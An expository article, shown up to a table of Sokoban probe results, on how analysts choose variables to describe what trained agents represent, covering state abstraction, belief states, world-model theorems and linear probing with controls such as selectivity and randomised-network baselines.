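# Choosing the variables that describe what a trained agent represents

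## What does an analyst choose when describing a trained agent?

In machine learning, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Examples include game-playing programs, robot controllers, and language models that operate a computer. Designers usually train an agent by writing a rule that gives a numerical reward when something desirable happens, such as winning a game. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent until its actions produce more reward. Training produces a policy, the rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does next.

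In most modern agents, a neural network computes the policy. The network takes in an observation as a list of numbers, transforms it layer by layer, and outputs a score for each possible action. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations. There are a great many of them for every input, and none is labeled. A researcher who wants to say what the agent keeps track of must therefore supply the labels, such as "the agent holds the key" or "the door is open". These are high-level variables, which are quantities that people can interpret. A handful of them stands in for the environment state, the full description of the agent's surroundings at one moment. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, where the state is a whole living room and the high-level description is the robot's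 place on a floor plan.

Researchers have two main tools for connecting high-level variables to activations. A probe is a small model trained to predict a variable from activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to a variable or to activations, made to observe its effects. The analyst must choose a variable before using either tool.

### A key, a door and 300 states

The grid world is a classic exercise for learning agents. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a maze in which the agent perceives its position, takes a step, and receives a reward if the step brings it to the goal. The Farama Foundation, which publishes test environments for agents, has a version called DoorKey, in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and then reach a green square. A smaller version of DoorKey is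 enough to show what an analyst decides.

For example, an agent might be trained in a room of 5 by 5 squares. A key always starts in the top left corner, and a door is in the wall beside the bottom right corner. The agent can step in four directions, pick up the key when standing on its square, and open the door when standing beside it with the key. It gets its reward for leaving the room. The walls are red, blue, green or yellow, chosen at random for each run, and their colour affects nothing.

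This room has 300 states. The agent can stand on 25 squares, and the walls can be any of four colours. "Has key" and "door open" are each true or false, but the agent cannot open the door without the key and never puts the key down, so only three of the four combinations occur: no key, key with the door shut, and key with the door open. Multiplying 25 × 3 × 4 gives 300. The Farama Foundation counts states in a similar way in its description of a taxi task on a 5 by 5 grid, where 25 taxi positions, 5 passenger locations and 4 destinations make 500 states, of which only 404 are reachable.

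If the analyst leaves out the colour, the 300 states collapse into 75, each standing for four states of the real room. This is a small state abstraction, a rule that groups environment states and treats the members of a group as the same. There is a theory about when states can be grouped this way without making the agent perform worse. They can be here, because wall colour never changes what the agent should do.

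In a room this small, the policy could be a lookup table with 300 rows, one action per row. The agent would play perfectly, but no part of the table would correspond to "has key". Good behaviour alone therefore doesn't show which variables, if any, the system uses.

### Which variables, how fine, and relative to what

A causal model is a set of variables plus equations that give the effect of changing each one. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock discuss causal models in general. They hold that the choice of variables is partly subjective and that there need be no uniquely right set, but that once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct.

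Some sets of variables are still better than others. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, and Suzy's rock arrives first. A model with three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, bottle shatters) treats the two throws alike and counts both as causes. If the model also records whether each rock hits the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts as the cause. A similar problem arises in the key-and-door room. An analyst who records only position and "has key" will see that the agent, when beside the door with the key, sometimes opens it and sometimes walks out. The behaviour looks erratic until the analyst adds "door open" as a variable. As a rough test of whether a model has enough variables, Halpern and Hitchcock suggest adding more. If the verdict of interest stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept the model.

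The analyst also chooses which values each variable can take. In another of their cases, a homeowner returns to a stuck front door that opens only with a solid push. A variable with two values, solid push or no solid push, is enough to describe this. But if he also forgot to disarm a burglar alarm that any push will trip, the variable needs three values (no push, normal push, solid push), because a normal push sets off the alarm without opening the door. The number of values a variable needs therefore depends on what else is in the model. In the Farama Foundation's *Unlock* environment, a door is open, closed or locked. In the 5 by 5 room, two values are enough, because opening the door unlocks it in the same action and nothing ever shuts it again.

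Setting a variable that is too coarse may have no definite effect. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) illustrates this with cholesterol. A model that includes total cholesterol but omits LDL and HDL does not determine what happens when the total rises, because that depends on which type rose. The same problem arises if an analyst of the key-and-door agent merges the last two stages into one yes-or-no variable, "some progress made". Setting it to "yes" while the agent stands beside the door has no definite effect, because the agent should open the door in one of the merged stages and leave in the other.

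Finer values have their own drawback, because they multiply the number of combinations. Ried and colleagues built an environment of objects that differ in mass, size and charge, with three coarse values for each property, which gave 27 kinds of object. Ten values per property would have given 1,000 kinds, most of them with little data.

The analyst's last choice, and the easiest to overlook, is what to measure position relative to. "Row 3, column 3" locates the agent relative to the room, while "two squares left and two up" locates the next target relative to the agent. In DoorKey, where the agent moves by turning left or right and going forward, the direction that "left" refers to can also change whenever the agent turns. As long as the key and the door stay put, an analyst who knows the stage of the task can convert either description into the other. If the analyst moves the key to another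 corner, the two descriptions predict different behavior. An agent that steers by the offset to a key it can see will go to the new corner, while one that learned a route square by square will go to the old corner, which is now empty.

### Two descriptions with the same content

Even with these decisions made sensibly, the result is not unique. The three reachable stages of the task fit two quite different vocabularies.

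| Stage | Has key | Door open | Current subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pick-up | no | no | fetch the key |
| Key in hand, door shut | yes | no | open the door |
| Door open | yes | yes | leave |

An analyst can work out the current subgoal from the two yes-or-no variables, "has key" and "door open", and vice versa, so a perfect record of ordinary play would fit both descriptions equally well. But "has key" and "door open" are facts about the room, while "current subgoal" sounds like a fact about the agent's plans, and nothing in the record justifies that suggestion.

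The two descriptions are equivalent only for states that occur. If a tester opens the door from outside before the agent has the key, a fourth combination appears, in which the door is open and the agent has no key. The pair of variables can describe this state, but the three-valued variable has no value for it. An analyst could stretch "leave" to include it, since leaving is now the right thing to do, but then "leave" would no longer show whether the agent has the key. Halpern and Hitchcock warn of the same fault in the rock story, where a single variable for whose rock hit the bottle cannot express that both did, or neither. Unusual states and interventions can therefore sometimes distinguish rival descriptions, but not always. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* reports a two-variable example by Frederick Eberhardt in which the choice may remain underdetermined even with interventions.

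Two descriptions can contain the same information without being equally helpful. The agent of Ried and colleagues receives each of its 27 objects only as a number from 1 to 27, and must predict how the object will behave in one of six experiments. The number already determines every outcome, but mass, size and charge add structure by showing how the outcomes are related. For instance, an object's results on a scale and when knocked go together because both depend on its mass.

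### Required, encoded, used

Suppose the analyst has chosen the variable "has key". The sentence "The agent represents whether it has the key" can then mean at least three things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the meanings of "representation" across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. It distinguishes whether an internal state carries information from whether that information is useful for the task, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. For a trained agent, the most important distinctions are between what the task requires, what the network encodes and what the network uses.

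A task requires a variable if no policy that ignores it can do as well as the best policy. An analyst can determine this from the rules of the task, without examining the network. From the centre of the room, the agent should head for the top left corner if it lacks the key and for the bottom right if it has it, so the task requires "has key" but not wall colour. Which variables are required depends on how the analyst states the task. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls makes no difference if the task is to find the way through, but it may matter a good deal if the task is to find food by any means, including climbing out.

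Whether the network encodes the variable is a question about its activations, and a probe supplies the evidence. Li and colleagues put the condition in mathematical form. Write *w* for the state of the room, α(*w*) for what the agent observes of it, and *f*₁ for the part of the network up to some layer, so that the activations there are *f*₁(α(*w*)). The analyst's variable is a function φ, with φ(*w*) = 1 if the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. The network encodes the variable at that layer if there is a simple function *g*, the probe, such that

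*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

for every state, or near enough. Both *g* and φ have to come from families of simple functions that the analyst fixes in advance. With no limit on *g*, the probe might do all the work itself. With no limit on φ, the analyst could take any function of the activations and declare its output to be the variable. Li and colleagues often have a linear function in mind for *g*. For φ they suggest functions that a person can reasonably understand, and they concede that this family is vague.

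A successful probe may show very little. If the agent sees the walls, their colour is in the input, so a probe will probably find it in the first layers regardless of training. Li and colleagues therefore call a description "learned" only when no comparably simple function of the raw input would yield it. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that the complete input constrains everything a deterministic network computes afterwards, so the interesting question is how the network organises the information in that input. A failed probe is also ambiguous. Baker and colleagues point out that signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

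To show that the network uses a variable, the researcher has to change something and observe the behaviour. Li and colleagues illustrate why decoding cannot show this with a layer that has two parts, where one part encodes the variable but all later layers read only the other. A probe can decode the variable from this layer even though the variable has no effect on what the network does. They contrast this with a network that OpenAI researchers trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers held that neuron at one value, the network wrote positive text, and when they held it at another, it wrote negative text, which is evidence that the network uses the variable.

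The gap also turns up in practice. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, examined a network that judges how one sentence bears on another. Their probes found information about how the noun phrases were related at nearly every location they considered. Interventions found only a few locations where that information made a difference to the output. (Their method, causal abstraction, checks whether a simple causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network.)

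None of the three claims guarantees another. A key-and-door network could encode wall colour perfectly and never use it. It could also use colour without needing to. From the centre of the room, going up first and going left first are equally short routes to the key, so a network might go up first in red rooms and left first in blue ones. An agent may not even have to encode something relevant to its task. Baker and colleagues give the example of a walking robot whose legs suit many kinds of ground, which may cope with rough terrain without any internal record of its texture.

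Everyday language blurs these distinctions. In a pilot study, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of models and found that roughly half can be read as claiming more than their methods support. One verb they single out is "encodes", which many readers will take causally, although a probe shows only a correlation. They blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings, which seems fair.

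All three claims depend on a variable that the analyst chooses before seeing any evidence. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that researchers must define the set of properties before a probing experiment can begin. The experiment will not test for properties they leave out. Suppose the network tracks the number of steps to its next target, which is first the key and then the door, but the analyst probes for the number of steps to the door. Before the agent picks up the key, the two numbers always add up to eight because the key and the door are at opposite corners, so one rises as the other falls. After the pick-up, the two numbers are identical. A linear probe trained on both stages will do badly, and the analyst may conclude that the network does not track distance at all.

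## Which distinctions does a task require an agent to make?

To avoid leaving out a variable, such as the distance to the next target, an analyst can start by examining the task instead of the network. If an agent would get less reward by treating two environment states alike, the difference between them is a candidate variable.

The theory describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the reward for each action in each state, the probability of each possible next state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts γ^*t* times as much as one that arrives immediately. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The optimal action value, *Q*\*(*s*, *a*), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and chooses as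 well as possible from then on:

*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max *Q*\*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *P* is the probability of moving to state *s*′, the sum runs over all next states, and the maximum is over the next action *a*′.

### Three rules for merging states

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) unifies earlier rules for merging states in a framework with five types of abstraction. Three of these types are enough to show how much depends on what merged states must share.

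The finest of the three rules for merging states is close to bisimulation. It merges two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same groups of merged states with the same probabilities. A coarser rule merges two states if every action has the same optimal value in both. The coarsest merges them if the same action is best in both. Each coarser rule merges every pair of states that a finer rule merges, and can merge others too.

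The key-and-door room from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving, γ is below 1, and a step into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The 300 states then collapse as follows.

| What merged states share | Groups left | Example of a merger |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | 75 | the same position and stage in a red room and a blue room |
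| Optimal action values | 51 | some inner squares at equal distances from the key |
| Optimal actions | 8 | every situation in which the only good move is a step right |

The finest rule removes only wall colour. The middle rule also merges other states. For example, when the agent has no key, it merges the centre square with the square in row 2, column 4. Both are four steps from the key, and in both a step up or left brings the agent closer while a step down or right takes it further away. But the square in row 2 is one step from the top wall and the centre is two, so an analyst who wants to predict where several steps up will lead has to distinguish them. The middle rule even treats the centre square when the door is shut as equivalent to the square above it when the door is open, because both are six actions from the end.

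Under the coarsest rule, "door open" makes almost no difference, because once the agent has the key it heads for the bottom right corner whether the door is open or not. The difference matters only when it gets there. The eight remaining groups mostly just label the agent's actions, so a probe that finds them near the end of the network has mostly found the output. This rule also discards information that an agent needs for learning. If an agent merges all the squares where "right" is best, it cannot tell that a step right has brought it closer. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) make a similar distinction in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. They say that separating states with different best actions helps an agent learn a policy, but a guarantee of good performance requires separating states with different action values.

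### When merged states are only similar

In many environments no two states are exactly alike. Finding exact matches in action value can also mean solving the whole task first, which defeats the purpose of simplifying it. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, a paper first published in 2016, therefore let states merge when they are merely similar. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that merged states differ by at most ε in the optimal value of any action. An agent that plans with the merged states and then follows its plan in the real environment loses at most

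2ε / (1 − γ)²

in discounted reward, from any starting state.

The proof first shows that averaging over merged states shifts the action values by at most ε/(1 − γ). One action may therefore be overvalued by that amount and another undervalued by as much, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent might make such a choice at every step, so the discounted losses can add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², which is zero when ε is zero.

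Raman and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Four states form a ring, and the agent can step left, step right or stay. Any action taken in state 1 or 3 gives a reward of 1, and any action in state 2 or 4 gives a reward of 0. The best plan is to stay in an odd state and step out of an even one.

Suppose the agent can use only one yes-or-no concept. With "even", it can follow the best plan exactly. With "divisible by 3", it recognises state 3 but has to take the same action in states 1, 2 and 4. Its best option is to keep stepping right until it reaches state 3 and then stay. With γ = 0.9 the returns are:

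| Starting state | Best possible | With "even" | With "divisible by 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.07 |

An agent with no concept at all would average 5, so "divisible by 3" is a much better variable than it looks.

The bound is far larger than the actual loss, which is at most 0.9. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 but only 8.1 in state 2, and "divisible by 3" merges these states, so ε is 1.9 and the bound is 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380. No agent can earn more than 10 in this ring, so even one that earned nothing would satisfy the bound. Abel and colleagues point out that the bound is meaningless once it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return. With γ = 0.9, that happens when ε reaches 0.05.

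The bound is so loose here because it allows for a harmful mistake at every step, forever, whereas the ring agent makes one mistake, in state 1, and soon afterwards settles in state 3. An analyst can use the bound to guarantee that merging nearly identical states does little harm, but not to estimate how much harm a coarse variable does. In a small task, it is better to calculate the loss directly, as in the table. Raman and colleagues also propose an algorithm that picks concepts by keeping ε small, but in part of their theory they have to assume that a smaller ε brings a higher return.

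### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Many agents receive observations that leave part of the environment's state hidden. Such an agent can instead base its actions on a belief state, which is the set of probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the possible environment states given the observations so far.

The tiger problem is a standard exercise. A tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The agent can open a door or listen, and when it listens it hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is

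(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85.

After two growls from the left, the probability is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. If one growl comes from each side, it goes back to 0.5. The order of the growls makes no difference, so the agent needs to remember only how many more came from the left than from the right.

An analyst might choose "the tiger is on the left" as the variable and train a probe to predict it from the agent's activations. Those activations depend on the growls, and after one growl even an ideal observer locates the tiger correctly only 85% of the time. A second growl doesn't raise the average. The two growls agree in 74.5% of cases, and the observer is then right 97% of the time, but in the other cases it has to guess, so the overall figure is still 85%. After three growls the limit is about 94%. A probe that scores 85% after one or two growls may therefore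 be reading a perfect agent, and one that scores well above the limit on a large sample suggests a fault in the test, such as a clue to the tiger's location that has leaked into the input. The belief is a better target for the probe, because an ideal agent's activations could determine it exactly.

Researchers have long known that a belief state is enough for optimal behaviour, but this doesn't prove that an agent needs one. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves results about what an agent does need, using regret, the percentage shortfall from the best achievable success rate. For example, an agent that remembers only the last growl cannot distinguish "left, left" from "right, right, left", although the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. If the agent has to bet on where the tiger is, it must bet the same way in both cases,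 so its average regret over the two is at least 41%. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent with low average regret cannot have a memory that merges many histories calling for opposite, confident bets.

How precise the agent's belief must be depends on the choices and payoffs it faces. An agent that only bets on a side should bet "left" whether its probability for left is 0.85 or 0.97, so it doesn't need to distinguish the two. Nayebi proves that simple bets like these do not, in general, allow a researcher to recover the agent's probabilities, but that bets against lotteries with various known odds do. Unequal payoffs can have a similar effect. Suppose that opening the safe door has a payoff of 10 and meeting the tiger has a payoff of −100. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected payoff of −6.5 after one growl from the left (probability 0.85) and about +6.7 after two (probability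 0.97), so the agent has to distinguish these probabilities.

### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their networks did not choose actions. They learned to predict the next symbol in a sequence produced by a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. Predicting as well as possible means keeping a belief about the hidden state and updating it after every symbol *x*:

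η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the current belief, a row of probabilities, and *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting *x* while moving from each hidden state to each hidden state. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the new entries, and dividing by that total makes them sum to 1. The tiger calculation has the same form. After a growl from the left, (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.425, 0.075), and dividing by the total gives (0.85, 0.15).

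One of the processes, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that can occur form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's last layer, which has 64 dimensions, to the correct beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone did not produce the fractal.

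In Mess3, however, a network that encoded only its next-symbol prediction would pass the same test, because beliefs and predictions contain the same information. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The first bit does not help to predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. This process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's encodings followed distances between beliefs closely (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (*R*² = 0.31). No single layer contained the full belief, so the researchers had to combine the activations of all layers to find it.

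The experiments used small networks and processes with at most five hidden states, and they did not establish how the networks update their beliefs. A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), describes an updating algorithm that relies on attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from earlier positions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) interprets the geometry in terms of predictions, which are similar for two contexts when their belief vectors overlap.

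A belief can sometimes be split into smaller variables without losing information. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies pairs of agents that influence each other. It proves that, under certain conditions, if the beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent after every update. A network can then store the two beliefs separately, which takes 20 numbers instead of 100 for two agents with ten hidden states each. Transformers trained on such pairs developed separable linear encodings, one for each agent.

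Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, studied six publicly available language models rather than purpose-built networks. They gave each one a sequence of 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model and trained linear probes to predict the correct belief from the activations. Three of the four families of processes were new, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Across 40 processes, the best *R*² for each ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. Inserting an unrelated belief into the part of the activations that the probe had identified made the language models' predictions much worse, while inserting a suitable one left them about as good as before. The researchers had selected processes that the models could already predict well, so the results show what accompanies good prediction but not how often it occurs. Most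 of the models' activations also allowed better predictions than the models made, so the models encoded more information than they used in their output.

### What an agent with many goals must model

To predict a whole sequence well, an agent must make nearly every distinction that affects how the sequence continues. An agent with a single goal can manage with far fewer, but each added goal may require it to distinguish states it could previously treat as the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can pursue enough goals must have learned how its environment works.

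They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent sees the full state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent's policy takes a goal as well as a history of states, and always gives the same action for the same input. Goals are sequences of up to *n* subgoals, such as "eventually reach this state" or "be in that state at the next step", and a goal may offer alternatives. For every such goal, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. A world model here is an estimate *P̂* of the probability *P* that an action taken in one state leads to another. Richens and colleagues show how to obtain one with an error of at most

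√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to infer probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a door sometimes sticks and always swings shut again, and a researcher wants to know how often "open" works. The researcher gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It must try the door 100 times and either succeed at most *k* times or succeed more than *k* times. The two alternatives begin with different actions, so the agent's first action reveals its choice. If "open" works 70% of the time, a competent agent will switch from the second alternative to the first when *k* rises to near 70.

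The error bound shrinks as goals get longer. For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error can be as large as 0.22 when *n* = 101, but is at most about 0.02 when *n* = 10,001. For rare transitions, the error can still be large relative to their probabilities. The result also fails for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at all such goals even when its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

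They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The method derives the model from the agent's behaviour, not its activations, so a researcher could apply it to a network whose internals are inaccessible, or to an enormous lookup table with an entry for every goal. The theorem therefore shows that the policy contains enough information to work out the transition probabilities. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. It also takes the list of states as given, so it does not show how to choose variables to describe them. The theorem does not apply to the key-and-door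 room as it stands, because the agent never puts the key down and so can never return to a state without it.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they cannot fully observe. Random choice requires a stricter standard, with δ below one half, because otherwise an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would qualify even though its choices reveal nothing. Oddly, the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it, and can perform optimally by moving at random after a well-chosen first action. Cifuentes notes that this oddity disappears if goals refer to observations instead, but then an agent can be optimal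 without knowing the underlying world. The wording of the goals therefore affects what the agent has to know. Nayebi reaches a similar conclusion about tests in general, namely that no theorem can show that an agent must make a distinction that its goals never test.

### From the task to one network

Theorems about a task apply to agents that reach a stated level of success, and a good score may fall short of that level. In the ring, the agent that knows only "divisible by 3" earns 95% of the best possible average return. It does not distinguish odd from even, though an analyst who saw that score might assume that it does.

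A network can also make distinctions that its task does not require, for example by encoding wall colour. Nayebi proves that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests must group histories in the same way, but only if neither makes unnecessary distinctions. Ordinary training does not guarantee that they won't. Even if they don't, the two agents need to agree only up to a reversible recoding, so the task does not determine whether a network stores "current subgoal" or the pair "has key" and "door open".

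A task also does not determine whether a simple probe can read the variable. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights were set by hand to perfectly predict the process with two random bits and a third that depends on them. The transformer has to carry the first bit forward until the third is due, but it does not encode the belief state linearly, so a linear probe for the belief state would fail.

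## How can one tell whether an agent encodes a chosen variable?

Researchers cannot determine what a particular network encodes from the theory of its task, so they have to examine its activations. They usually do this with a linear probe, which is simple to fit, but a good score is easy to misinterpret.

### Fitting a probe

Take the variable "has key" in the key-and-door room. The researcher lets the trained agent play many episodes, which are complete runs from start to exit, and labels every moment 1 if the agent holds the key and 0 if it doesn't. At each moment the researcher also records the activations of one layer. If the layer has 32 units, this gives a list of 32 numbers, **h**. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

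P(has key) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w**·**h** + *b*)))

Here **w**·**h** is the weighted sum and *b* is a constant. Fitting the probe means finding the **w** and *b* that make the recorded labels most probable. The agent's network does not change during fitting.

If the variable has several values, such as four directions, each value *k* gets its own weights and score, *l*ₖ = **w**ₖ·**h** + *b*ₖ, and the probe predicts the value with the highest score. Each **w**ₖ also defines a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can intervene simply by adding **w**ₖ to the activations, which raises the score for value *k*.

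The last step is to test the probe on episodes that were not used to fit it. Holding out random moments is not enough, because two consecutive moments of an episode are nearly identical, so a probe could do well on one by having memorised the other.

Accuracy is a poor measure when one value is much more common than the rest. Suppose a variable has five values and one of them, "never", applies 90% of the time. A probe that always answers "never" is then 90% accurate and useless. Researchers therefore often report an F1 score for each value, which combines precision (how many of the probe's predictions of that value are right) with recall (how many true cases it finds):

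F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the values. The useless probe gets an F1 of 0.95 for "never" and 0 for the other four values, so its macro F1 is only 0.19.

### Why a high score proves little

The probe may have memorised the answers. The key-and-door room has 300 states. If a layer has at least 300 units and the activations for the different states are linearly independent, a linear probe can reproduce any labelling of the states, including one made by tossing coins. Testing on new episodes would not reveal this, because the same 300 states recur.

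Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to check whether a probe relies on what the network encodes or learns the task itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language network, to predict grammatical properties such as part of speech. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them well must have learned them itself. They call the difference between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the random ones selectivity, and they found that popular probes were not selective. Measuring selectivity could also change a conclusion about the network. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech than probes on its second, but those on the second were substantially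 more selective.

A selective probe may still be decoding something already obvious in the input, such as wall colour when the agent can see the walls. Researchers therefore fit the same kind of probe to the raw observations and measure how much better the probe fitted to the activations performs.

That comparison can still overstate what the network has learned, because even random processing can make a variable easier to read. For example, a linear probe cannot compute the pointless variable "either the key is gone or the walls are red, but not both" from the two separate facts. But a wide layer with random weights mixes the facts in many nonlinear ways, and a linear probe can often compute the variable from those mixtures. Probing an untrained copy of the network as well controls for this effect.

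*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is about this kind of false discovery. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for BERT, a widely used language network, with its weights set at random. Using the network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe predicted better than chance whether a sentence was favourable. This is possible because the activations of a random network still carry information about the words in a review.

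The paper recommends running the whole analysis on randomised networks too, and crediting the trained network only with what goes beyond them. For probing, this test removed some false discoveries and made many other effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise one block of the network at a time, or use copies from partway through training, to narrow down where a result comes from. (Methods that rely on interventions can also produce explanations for random networks if they allow very flexible maps.)

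An example from neuroscience shows that even untrained networks can appear to encode position. Place cells are neurons in the brain's hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and researchers commonly regard them as part of an internal map. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for similar units in networks trained only to recognise objects in images. They showed the networks views from different positions in a simulated room. Many units responded like place cells, and others like border cells and head-direction cells. Untrained networks with random weights also contained such units, and a probe could decode position from them. When Luo and colleagues left out the units that looked spatial, they could still decode position from the rest.

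A likely reason is that views from neighbouring spots look alike. Almost any network will respond similarly to similar images, so some of its units will happen to respond most strongly in one part of the room. An analyst who found such units in a navigating agent could easily mistake them for a learned map.

Training can also leave a network with information that its task does not need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense could not help. Probes still detected the property, and much of that information came from the ready-made word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) that the networks started with. In artificial tasks, probes detected properties with accuracy well above chance even when the properties varied at random.

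These controls help show where information came from, but they cannot show that a network ignores that information. For example, the key-and-door agent can see that the key is gone, so "has key" would fail the comparison with raw observations, even though the agent has to use this variable to leave the room.

### Predicting the agent's moves in Sokoban

Evidence that an agent encodes a variable is harder to dismiss when the variable describes the agent's future, because the observation does not contain it. Two groups have tested such variables on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

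In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network is recurrent, so it carries activations over from one step to the next. It runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick". Each layer keeps a list of 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board, so a researcher can probe one square at a time. The training was model-free, meaning that the agent received neither a model of how boxes move nor a procedure for searching through possible moves. After 250 million training steps, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen before.

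Bush and colleagues reasoned that a planning agent would need to keep track of what will happen on each square, because the rules of Sokoban are local. They chose two variables:

- the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each variable takes one of five values: up, down, left, right or never. The researcher can assign these labels only after the episode ends, and they depend on how this particular agent plays.

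Bush and colleagues fitted the probes to 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from separate levels. The smallest probes took the 32 numbers for a single square as input and had 160 weights, which leaves little room for memorising. Larger ones took a 3 by 3 patch. As a baseline, they fitted the same kinds of probe to the raw observation, which records what is on each square. The macro F1 scores below are averages of the scores they report for the five values.

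| Variable | Probe reads | Raw observation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | 1 square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent's next step onto the square | 3 by 3 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 1 square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 3 by 3 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

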